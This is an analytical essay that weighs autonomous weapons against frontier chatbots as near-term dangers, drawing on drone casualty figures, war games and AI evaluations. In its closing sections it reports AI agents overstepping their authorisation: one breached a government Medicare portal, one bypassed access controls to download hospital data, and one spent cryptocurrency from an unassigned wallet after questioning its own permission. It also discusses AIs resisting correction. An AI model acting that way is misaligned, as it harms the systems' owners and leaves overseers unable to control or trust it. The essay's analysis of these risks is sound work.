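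Machine-finished attacks (step 2) have very probably killed thousands of people. They include strikes by drones with terminal guidance, by Gerans and other long-range drones that fly to coordinates, and by small Ukrainian swarms that coordinate an attack among themselves under a single pilot. A Ukrainian officer quoted in *Autonomous Systems Wage War* says of these swarms, "You set the target and they do the rest." If terminal guidance played a part in even a tenth of the 156,735 casualties that Ukraine counted over five months, that would be more than 15,000 soldiers killed or wounded. The tenth is a guess, and if guidance doubles the hit rate, about half of those casualties would have happened without it.

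Machine selection (steps 3 and 4) accounts for very few documented deaths. Three people died in Zaporizhzhia, where nobody was steering the drone, but its software may not have chosen a target before the crash. The test near Bakhmut may have killed about two soldiers, according to one manufacturer. The reports from Libya and Crimea don't establish any deaths. The UN verified 2,957 civilian deaths in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026, so the three in Zaporizhzhia were about one in a thousand of them.

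Investigators have surely missed some cases, but even if they had found only one civilian death in a hundred, the true number would be 300, about a tenth of the civilians killed in Ukraine in those months. The count for soldiers is much more uncertain, because hardly anyone investigates which drone killed a particular soldier.

How well the first step of the argument holds up depends on which deaths one counts.

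| What counts as machine targeting | Deaths so far | Weakness as a premise |
|---|---|---|
| Software selects the target | Three documented, about two more alleged | Very few deaths, and doubts about each case |
| Software finishes the attack | Probably thousands, mostly soldiers | Also covers guided missiles that are decades old |
| Any armed drone | Over 1,630 civilians in Sudan in ten months; probably most military casualties in Ukraine | Mostly people choosing targets by video or coordinates |
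| Software proposes targets for people to approve | Unknown, possibly thousands in Gaza | People approved the strikes, and the software is not a weapon |

Proponents who want to cite large numbers of deaths therefore have to count weapons that people aim, because they can attribute only a handful to weapons that choose their own targets. The argument misleads when it uses deaths from the first kind of weapon (third row) to support fear of the second (first row). Terminal guidance (second row) is the best compromise, because it is recent, uses AI and makes drones deadlier. But a person still chooses the target, and most critics of autonomous weapons want to protect that choice.

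Marcetic's argument is strongest on the fourth row. He attributes the strike on the school in Minab partly to staff who assumed that Maven would catch errors in their intelligence. Targeting aids may well have contributed to more civilian deaths than all the drones that chose their own targets. But that would be a reason to regulate the software that armies use to plan strikes, which a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect.

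The argument also depends on whose deaths count as harm. Most people killed in machine-finished attacks were probably soldiers, whom the law of war allows an enemy to attack. A Ukrainian might regard a guided drone that stops a Russian assault as protection. Someone who opposes all killing in war can count the soldiers' deaths as harm done by drones, but would have the same objection to artillery. Civilian deaths are a fairer measure of harm, but the evidence that machines selected the targets is weakest for those deaths.

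### Does the trend matter more than the count?

Proponents can reply that the number of deaths so far is the wrong measure, because any new weapon has killed few people when armies first use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments should set limits before armies deploy weapons that exceed them, because returning to less autonomy afterwards is much harder. On this view, waiting for thousands of deaths would mean waiting until armies had built their plans around the weapons. Muir's point about gradual change supports this, since there may never be a single event shocking enough to make governments act.

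Some developments since 2024 fit their forecast. They named the Jetson Orin, a cheap Nvidia computer, as typical of the hardware these weapons need, and two years later investigators found Jetson Orin modules in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. Terminal guidance has gone from small orders to mass production. Both sides in Ukraine have tested drones that choose their own targets.

The rise in deaths from drones is weaker evidence, because people steered or aimed nearly all of those drones. A rise from no documented deaths to three is too small to extrapolate from. Some changes have been away from autonomy, such as the spread of fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls until impact. The number of armies building and testing weapons that select targets is a better guide to the future than the number of people killed by drones of all kinds.

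The reply is good, but it changes the argument. If the trend is what matters, current deaths no longer make the weapons the nearer danger. They are nearer only if the harm forecast from them is sooner or more certain than the harm forecast from frontier chatbots. Those who worry about chatbots also rely on a trend in what the models can do. It would be inconsistent to dismiss their worry as hypothetical because few people have died, while asking for patience with the small number of deaths in which a machine selected the target.

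## Whether the harm will grow: cheap copies, mass attacks and easier wars

Autonomous weapons have killed few people so far, so the case for treating them as the nearer danger depends on the harm growing. Proponents expect it to grow even if the technology hardly improves. They predict that cheap copies will spread to more armies and armed groups, that a few people will be able to kill very many, and that governments will go to war more readily when machines do the fighting. Each prediction could be right even if the others are wrong.

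### Cheap copies

Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can track. A drone that picks its own target needs a camera, a small computer and recognition software, all of which civilian companies develop for other purposes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, an American military drone that uses a Jetson Orin computer. The computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, far below the 2023 American export limit of 4,800 trillion, so the limit didn't stop anyone from buying a computer good enough for a weapon.

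They expect good military data to be scarcer than chips or programmers, because software needs many pictures of tanks and soldiers to learn to recognise them. Governments could slow the spread of the weapons by guarding this data and the software trained on it. But some data is already crossing borders. Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Anyone who steals the trained software can also copy it for almost nothing.

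The aircraft are cheap too. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports an extreme example. Such hits are rare, and a fair comparison would include the cost of all the drones that missed. Still, Ukraine evidently thinks the drones are worth the money. By October 2026, its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many.

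Large numbers can make up for low quality. Burdette (2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI that take advantage of having more forces, in a report for the research institute RAND titled *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives an example from the report's model in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 advanced ones, even though the advanced drones can destroy nine enemies for every loss.

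The numbers fit Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War that multiplies the quality of each aircraft by the square of their number. The advanced force scores 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the simple one 950² = 902,500. In a fight to the finish, about 300 simple drones would survive. The margin is thin, since a force of 890 simple drones would lose. The formula assumes that every drone can reach every enemy, which is rarely true in a real battle.

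Few armed groups could build enough drones to benefit from this. They also need explosives, which are harder to obtain than hobby drones. Even a large country has to manufacture warheads separately from drones. Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine has made 8–9 million FPV drones this year"). A group planning a large attack would also have to store and move its weapons without anyone noticing.

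Better software reduces the need for skilled pilots, but it doesn't solve these problems. As it spreads, the number of people who can carry out a small attack will probably grow faster than the size of the largest attack an armed group could manage.

Defences are also improving, but their value depends on the drone they have to stop. A Ukrainian charity says its interceptor drones cost under $2,000 each and can bring down a Geran, which costs at least 25 times as much. But a $2,000 interceptor would cost five times as much as a $400 FPV drone. Most cities far from a war presumably have no interceptors.

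### Could a few people kill as many as a nuclear bomb?

The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, among others, argue that some autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre says the defining property of a weapon of mass destruction is that a single person can use it to kill many people with very little support. An army with rifles needs more soldiers to kill more people, but one person could in principle launch any number of drones that find their own targets. Ordinary FPV drones don't allow this, because each needs a pilot.

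Aguirre's cost estimate is for very small drones designed to kill people, which no country is known to mass-produce. He supposes that each costs $100, that half of them kill someone, and that delivery doubles the cost. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He also thinks attackers would be more willing to use these drones than nuclear weapons, because the drones could leave a city's buildings intact and select victims, for example by ethnic group.

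In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set a higher threshold, asking whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They conclude that this is unlikely in the near future, partly because of cost and production constraints.

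The table compares Aguirre's estimate of the cost of a drone attack with published cost estimates for nuclear weapons. It also shows what the same attack would cost at $400 per drone, the price Chiu gives for a first-person-view (FPV) drone.

| Weapon | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Drones to kill 100,000 people, at $100 each | $40 million |
| The same attack, at $400 each | $160 million |
| American B61 nuclear bomb | $4.9 million, plus $42 million for a bomber that carries 20 |
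| American Minuteman III missile with three warheads | $48.5 million |
| North Korean nuclear warhead | $18–53 million |

Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. That matters to a nuclear power choosing between the two, but not to a government without a nuclear programme, which can't buy a nuclear bomb such as the B61. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that drones could appeal to such a government because building them requires no fissile material.

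Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. If half of all drones killed someone, a million deaths would take two million drones, a thousand times the forecast for attack drones. Civilian production was much larger, with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020. Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on this scale could become possible if all the consumer drone factories switched to weapons, but considered this unrealistic.

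Production in 2026 has made that part of their argument out of date. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, told RBC-Ukraine that the country would make 8–9 million FPV drones this year, not counting interceptors, bombers or fixed-wing drones. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed to double that (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At Firsov's rate, Ukraine builds 2,000 FPV drones about every two hours and two million in about three months. Both men have reason to give high figures, but even a quarter of that output would be enough for two million drones in a year.

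The war also suggests that Aguirre's 50% success rate is too high, at least against soldiers. Ukraine claimed that its drones killed or wounded about 31,000 Russians a month in early 2026. That is roughly one casualty for every 21 to 24 FPV drones it builds, or about $9,000 in drones per casualty. At that rate, a million casualties would take more than 20 million drones. Civilians who don't expect an attack would be easier to hit than soldiers in trenches, and many of Ukraine's drones attack vehicles or are still in storage, so the success rate against a city is probably between Ukraine's rate and Aguirre's 50%.

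The difficulty of delivering the drones is a stronger objection, and Maas and colleagues mention it only in passing. Most of these millions of drones have a short range, so an attacker would have to bring them close to the victims. Ukraine makes only about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). People also pilot most of the drones Ukraine builds. One person could use a million of them only if software could reliably find the targets, and armies are still testing such software.

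Maas and colleagues are therefore probably still right that a million deaths is unlikely in the next few years, but because of delivery problems and the limits of current software, not a shortage of drones. They also disagree with Aguirre less than it seems. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is far above the death toll of the Hiroshima bomb, which killed at least 140,000 people. They accept that swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in a city, which is the danger Aguirre's figures describe.

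### Would robots make wars easier to start?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry more about the number of wars than about the number of deaths in each attack. When a government's own soldiers die, voters may turn against the war. If machines replace most of those soldiers, attacking a weaker country becomes less politically risky. They also expect more small clashes between equally strong countries, and any of these clashes could grow into a larger war. A weaker country that can't kill the attacker's soldiers, they expect, may turn to terrorism instead.

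A weapon can therefore reduce deaths in each war and still increase total deaths if it makes wars more common. Suppose robots reduce deaths in each war by 30% but make wars 50% more common. Total deaths would then rise by 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why better targeting wouldn't answer the objection.

Aguirre applies similar reasoning to nuclear war, which he thinks would kill one to seven billion people. He cites estimates of its likelihood over the next few decades that range from 0.5% to 20%. If autonomous weapons increased that likelihood by a tenth, expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million, probably more than the number of lives robots could save by replacing soldiers. But the one-tenth increase is an assumption, and nobody has shown that these weapons make nuclear war more likely.

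RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting, but none of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation also recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its own chances in a war and to mobilise more cheaply, because this would make its promises to defend other countries more credible.

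The evidence on public opinion is mixed. The dissertation found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. This counts against the argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, although Russians may not answer such questions frankly. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites American studies that support their argument, in which presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

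The war in Ukraine doesn't fit the argument well. Russia invaded with a large army and has kept attacking despite enormous losses, so fear of casualties evidently doesn't restrain every government. Drones have also made attacking harder. Firsov says Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 soldiers early in the war to two to four, because drones can find and catch almost anyone who moves. If robots continue to help defenders more than attackers, they could discourage some invasions.

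Autonomous weapons may not change the outcome of a conflict much. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) found in a war game about Taiwan that undersea drones could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese attack, but not decisively. The drones were promising for surveillance and for attacks at narrow sea passages, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

### What happens when a country loses a robot

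Robots may also help stop a crisis from becoming a war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg tested whether having a crew aboard a downed aircraft changed how planners responded. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which played American planners in a crisis between two fictional countries. One had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an uncrewed Predator, and three learned that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died.

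All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew would have been one in 35. Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and proposed responses such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and a show of force.

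A survey of 158 American officers supported the result. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site, and preferred milder ones when the lost aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed. The difference remained even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone don't seem to explain it.

The experiment tested remote-controlled drones, not autonomous weapons, and the players were American military personnel rather than politicians. It also measured only how a country responds to losing a drone. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they don't expect retaliation, so restraint could lead to more incidents.

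A drone can also provoke the country it enters, even with no crew aboard. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* describes an Iranian drone that flew into Israeli airspace in 2018. Israel shot it down and then attacked 12 related targets in Syria, losing a crewed aircraft in the process.

### Could machines start a war by accident?

If two countries' autonomous weapons meet, one may react to the other before anyone has time to think or intervene. Aguirre argues that this problem will get worse as the weapons improve. Commanders want to know how their own weapons will behave, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Armies will therefore be tempted to make their weapons faster and less predictable, and a pause to let people calm things down may look like a military weakness.

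One war game supports part of this argument. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. It also suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. But RAND describes the work as exploratory, and a single game can show only that such escalation is possible, not how often it would happen.

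Players in the same game also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve. A government might hope that an enemy would back down if it knew an attack would trigger an automatic response. This is dangerous because the signal works by making a war harder to stop. The report also suggests that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking a crewed weapon would kill people and make retaliation more likely.

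Old rules can also cause confusion. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, ran a war game on uncrewed craft for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. According to Breaking Defense, he concluded that existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air are inadequate. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping a lookout, while others cover only crewed craft. New rules would help even if nobody agreed to limit autonomous weapons.

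An accidental clash between drones would have to escalate much further to become a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. A country confident in those forces has less reason to launch early. The article adds that people may rely on AI less blindly as they gain experience with it. Neither point offers much reassurance about conventional war, which could kill many thousands of people.

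### Weapons that can't refuse an order

Soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. With reliable armed robots, the plotters might not have needed the unit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that robots which replace troops on the ground threaten representative government unless there are safeguards against tyrannical use.

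A weapon that always obeys removes one of the existing barriers to atrocities. Aguirre points out that making the robots disobedient is not an easy solution, because a weapon that can reject an illegal order may also reject a lawful one or resist people's attempts to control it. Engineers could instead require several officials to approve certain uses, but a small group that controlled the software might be able to remove that requirement.

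A soldier's refusal doesn't always prevent a massacre. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government found others who would, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Replacing soldiers with robots would still remove an important safeguard, because the possibility of refusal also discourages leaders from giving such orders.

For now, robots depend on too many people to make a coup easy. Soldiers outnumbered machines by about three to one in the attack near Lyptsi, and operators, mechanics and suppliers could all refuse to help. As autonomy improves, a leader will need fewer people to cooperate. A government that already controls the army could also use the weapons to stay in power, which would be easier than seizing it. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the uses that researchers have not studied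 enough.

### Which forecasts have evidence behind them

The spread of cheap drones has the best evidence, because it is already happening and orders, prices and production figures all show it. But most of that evidence concerns states, and drones that people aim. The evidence that robots make wars easier to start is weaker and mixed, and the best experiment found that losing a drone leads to more restraint. The evidence for accidental escalation is one exploratory war game and some plausible reasoning. Warnings about mass killing by swarms and coups by obedient robots rest almost entirely on argument, since there is no known case of either.

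The harm will therefore probably grow even without a technical breakthrough, mainly through more small attacks. The worst forecasts would come true only if software could find its own targets reliably, in large numbers and with little human help. Developing that software may not take a breakthrough, but it will take more than building more of today's drones.

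## The comparison with frontier chatbots

The third step of the argument is that the dangers of frontier chatbots are further off or less certain than those of autonomous weapons. This claim was easier to defend in 2024, when Simmons-Edler and colleagues published their paper, than at the end of 2026. Leading models can now break into a well-defended test network without help, some have attacked real systems that nobody told them to attack, and bereaved families are suing over deaths they blame on a chatbot.

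### What the models can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no weak spot for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models still broke in, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half the price of a cheap FPV drone.

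The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. The network had no security team trying to remove the intruder, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, progress has been fast, given that no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

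OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI says its results support that rating. The label means a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Some models have also misbehaved outside simulations. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI systems acted without its authorisation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of them happened in May or June. On 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines breached a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*). OpenAI did not find out for months. Australia's prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable"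 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*).

In another case, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In a third, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. Both models wrote out their reasoning as they worked. The first model's reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were ethical, and the second's about whether it had permission, but both models went ahead.

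None of these cases is known to have hurt anyone. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing. The delay in noticing is more worrying than the damage, because a company can't stop an agent it doesn't know is misbehaving. The 19 cases don't show how common the problem is, since they include only what OpenAI found and chose to publish.

### Can a chatbot help someone make a virus?

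The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, though less so than it first looks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy rather than a dangerous one. The researchers randomly chose who could use the leading models of summer 2025, with their safety filters off, and who had only the internet.

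Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a large effect. Its results are compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with models were more likely to reach the step than people without them. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

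Models help much more when the work is on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests both groups took. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

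The two studies are consistent if models supply knowledge but not hands-on skill. In that case, an amateur virologist has the same kind of problem as an armed group that wants a drone swarm, because software is easier to get than physical skill or materials. But a contagious virus spreads by itself, whereas each drone needs its own warhead. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

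### Deaths and lawsuits

OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Other plaintiffs blame the product's design, including a mother whose daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

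The allegations go beyond suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) describes a man who alleges ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Eight US states filed their own suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble ones Meta had recently settled.

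KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the San Francisco cases have not yet resolved whether a developer can be held legally responsible for such deaths. Not every suit concerns a death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health.

When a drone explodes beside someone, the cause of death is clear, but it may be impossible to establish whether software chose the target. If a chatbot is blamed for a suicide, a court can read exactly what it wrote but may not be able to tell whether it caused the death, because suicide usually has several causes and the person might have died anyway. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have killed themselves without it, and it may have talked others out of suicide.

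If each of the 33 suits concerned one death, the total would be more than six times the roughly five documented or alleged deaths from weapons that may have chosen their own target. So a proponent who counts only those weapons can't say that they have killed more people than chatbots have. Armed drones as a whole have killed far more people than chatbots, but people aimed nearly all of those drones.

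### Five points of comparison

The table compares weapons that select their own targets with frontier chatbots, including those that run as agents.

| Point | Autonomous weapons | Frontier chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | Three documented and about two alleged | Probably more alleged, with the cause in dispute |
| Speed of change | Fast; both sides in Ukraine have gone from terminal guidance to trials of machine selection in about two years | Faster; from a weak test network to a hardened one in eight months |
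| Worst case | Mass killing in a city, or a clash that grows into a nuclear war | An engineered pandemic, or permanent loss of control over AI |
| Reversibility | Armies can withdraw the weapons, though they may not want to | Companies can withdraw a model they control; a loss of control might be permanent |
| Who can stop it | Many armies and manufacturers, some of them at war | A few companies and their governments, for now |

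Autonomous weapons are harder to stop today than frontier models. A government that wants to halt the training of frontier models has to deal with a few companies, whose data centres are too big to hide. It would have to persuade armies that may be fighting for survival to give up autonomous drones, and the cameras and computers used in the drones would still be on sale everywhere. This difference is partly temporary, because a developer can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

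Frontier models can also spread faster. A company can give a new model to all its customers in a day, while an army has to build, arm and transport each drone. But the company can change or withdraw the model just as quickly, provided it knows something is wrong.

The third step of the argument is therefore only partly right. An attack by a drone that picks its own target is a nearer and more certain danger than human extinction caused by AI, and has probably happened already. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the weapons mainly with superintelligence. Frontier chatbots also create dangers at least as near as the weapons, such as a model that could hack into a hospital's network.

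### Harm that allows second chances

People who worry most about losing control of AI can accept the whole case against autonomous weapons and still reject its conclusion. They argue that the harm weapons do has limits. Drones run out of battery, armies run out of warheads, and the survivors of even a terrible attack can ban the weapon or build a defence against it. A war that used every nuclear weapon might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but humanity would probably survive.

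If an AI far more capable than people pursued a goal its makers had not intended, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it. It might be able to do so, and then its makers would not get a second attempt. It would not need guns to kill everyone. People have driven many species to extinction without hunting them, by taking the land they lived on.

On this view, keeping AI away from weapons does little to prevent the worst outcome. If people can still switch off a rogue AI that has weapons, they face a disaster they can recover from. If they can't switch it off, it could probably acquire weapons, or whatever else it needed, by itself. This reasoning holds for the two extremes but neglects the cases in between. An AI might be able to take over weapons that are already networked and automated, but not to build its own arsenal. Armies that automate their weapons would make that AI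 much more dangerous.

Even an unlikely worst case can outweigh a nearer danger if it is this large. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. At 10%, the expected death toll would be 800 million of the eight billion people alive, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

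The first reply is that nobody can measure that probability. Hubinger's figure is an informed personal judgement, and there is no record of past losses of control that could be used to calculate a better one. A number that could reasonably be 1,000 times lower is a poor basis for deciding whom to help. Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks the worst fears are exaggerated because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and because people would have other powerful AIs to help them fight back. He worries more about people using AI to hurt each other.

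Franzen's point about other AIs is somewhat persuasive, but the claim about intelligence isn't, because knowing what people consider right is different from acting on it. The OpenAI model that downloaded the hospital data, for example, raised the ethical question itself and then ignored it.

The forecast of extinction is uncertain, which is a reason not to treat extinction as the only danger that matters, but also a reason not to assume there will be plenty of time. The forecast of mass killing by drone swarms is uncertain too, and neither event has happened.

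A second reply is that present victims have a stronger claim than people whose deaths are only forecast. But this doesn't give autonomous weapons priority over chatbots, because the teenagers in the San Francisco lawsuits are as identifiable as the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia. The reply most strongly supports protecting civilians from drones that people aim, and a rule about autonomy would hardly affect those drones.

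Aguirre argues instead that rules for autonomous weapons would be practice for governing much stronger AI, which could be true even if weapons are not the greater danger. Both involve military secrecy, machines whose behaviour is hard to predict, and rival governments that fear falling behind. Many bodies that work on AI rules leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so governments get no practice at the part that would matter most in a race for powerful AI. Autonomous weapons are also unpopular with the public and with most AI researchers, which should make them one of the easier places to start.

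A weapons treaty would be a poor model for controlling the most powerful AI if companies build it for commercial purposes, as they may. A weak rule could set a bad precedent. If governments agreed only that someone must press a "confirm" button before each strike, they might conclude that a formality counts as human control. Failed negotiations might also use up goodwill, although past arms treaties arguably made later ones easier by creating habits and institutions.

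Timing is the bigger problem for this argument. When Aguirre published it in 2020, it was reasonable to expect many years of practice on weapons before having to govern stronger AI. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for companies and governments to cooperate on the pace of frontier AI itself, so the practice now overlaps with the task it was meant to prepare for. The argument is still a good reason to regulate weapons. But because it assumes that stronger AI matters more, it can't support the conclusion that weapons deserve attention first.

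That conclusion also assumes that attention given to one danger is taken from the other. This is partly true, since ministers and journalists have limited time. But a government can employ both arms-control lawyers to negotiate with generals and engineers to test models for hacking ability, and neither group could easily do the other's job.

### What surveys ask

No published survey appears to have asked experts or the public to rank autonomous weapons against frontier chatbots. The closest evidence is a poll dated 9 September 2026, with about 2,300 responses, by Blue Rose Research, an American firm aligned with the Democratic Party. Franzen reports that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. In the same poll, 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years.

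The poll shows that many Americans take the most extreme danger seriously, but it doesn't show which danger they think is nearer. Because the statement includes the word "eventually", someone who expects the threat in 200 years could agree with it. "Advanced AI" could mean a chatbot or a drone, so some respondents may well have been imagining killer robots.

The timing also matters, because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic the day before, saying publicly that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. A Bloomberg journalist described the results as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week, and such a rapid shift may reverse. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had already criticised the firm's AI polling for leading questions.

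A more useful survey would separate timing from severity. It could ask which of several named dangers will kill the most people in the next five years, and then which could do the most harm in the next 50. It would also define each danger, so that respondents know whether "weapon" includes a drone that a person flies. Experts should answer the same questions, with separate results for people who study weapons and people who build language models, since each group knows one side of the comparison much better than the other.

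### Language models at war

Weapons and chatbots are still mostly separate inside a drone, where the software that recognises a truck is a small image model running on a cheap computer, while a frontier chatbot runs in a data centre. The separation is breaking down in the earlier decisions that lead to a strike.

In March, Defense One (2026) described Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as part of Maven, the American targeting aid, at US Central Command. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had announced a strategy in January for an "AI-first" military, with AI supporting everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Other militaries are also adopting AI. Chinese procurement documents show tests of AI for finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder, and NATO members use AI to track the tankers that Russia uses to evade sanctions.

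A government can also use a chatbot for military purposes without a contract with the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to track American naval forces from public information and assemble material for targeting them. The user also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. Anthropic was able to disrupt this because the user was working through Anthropic's own service.

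Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders insist on a distinction between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. An incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, shows how much damage AI can do in a supporting role. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident that September.

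An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. American aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the interception.

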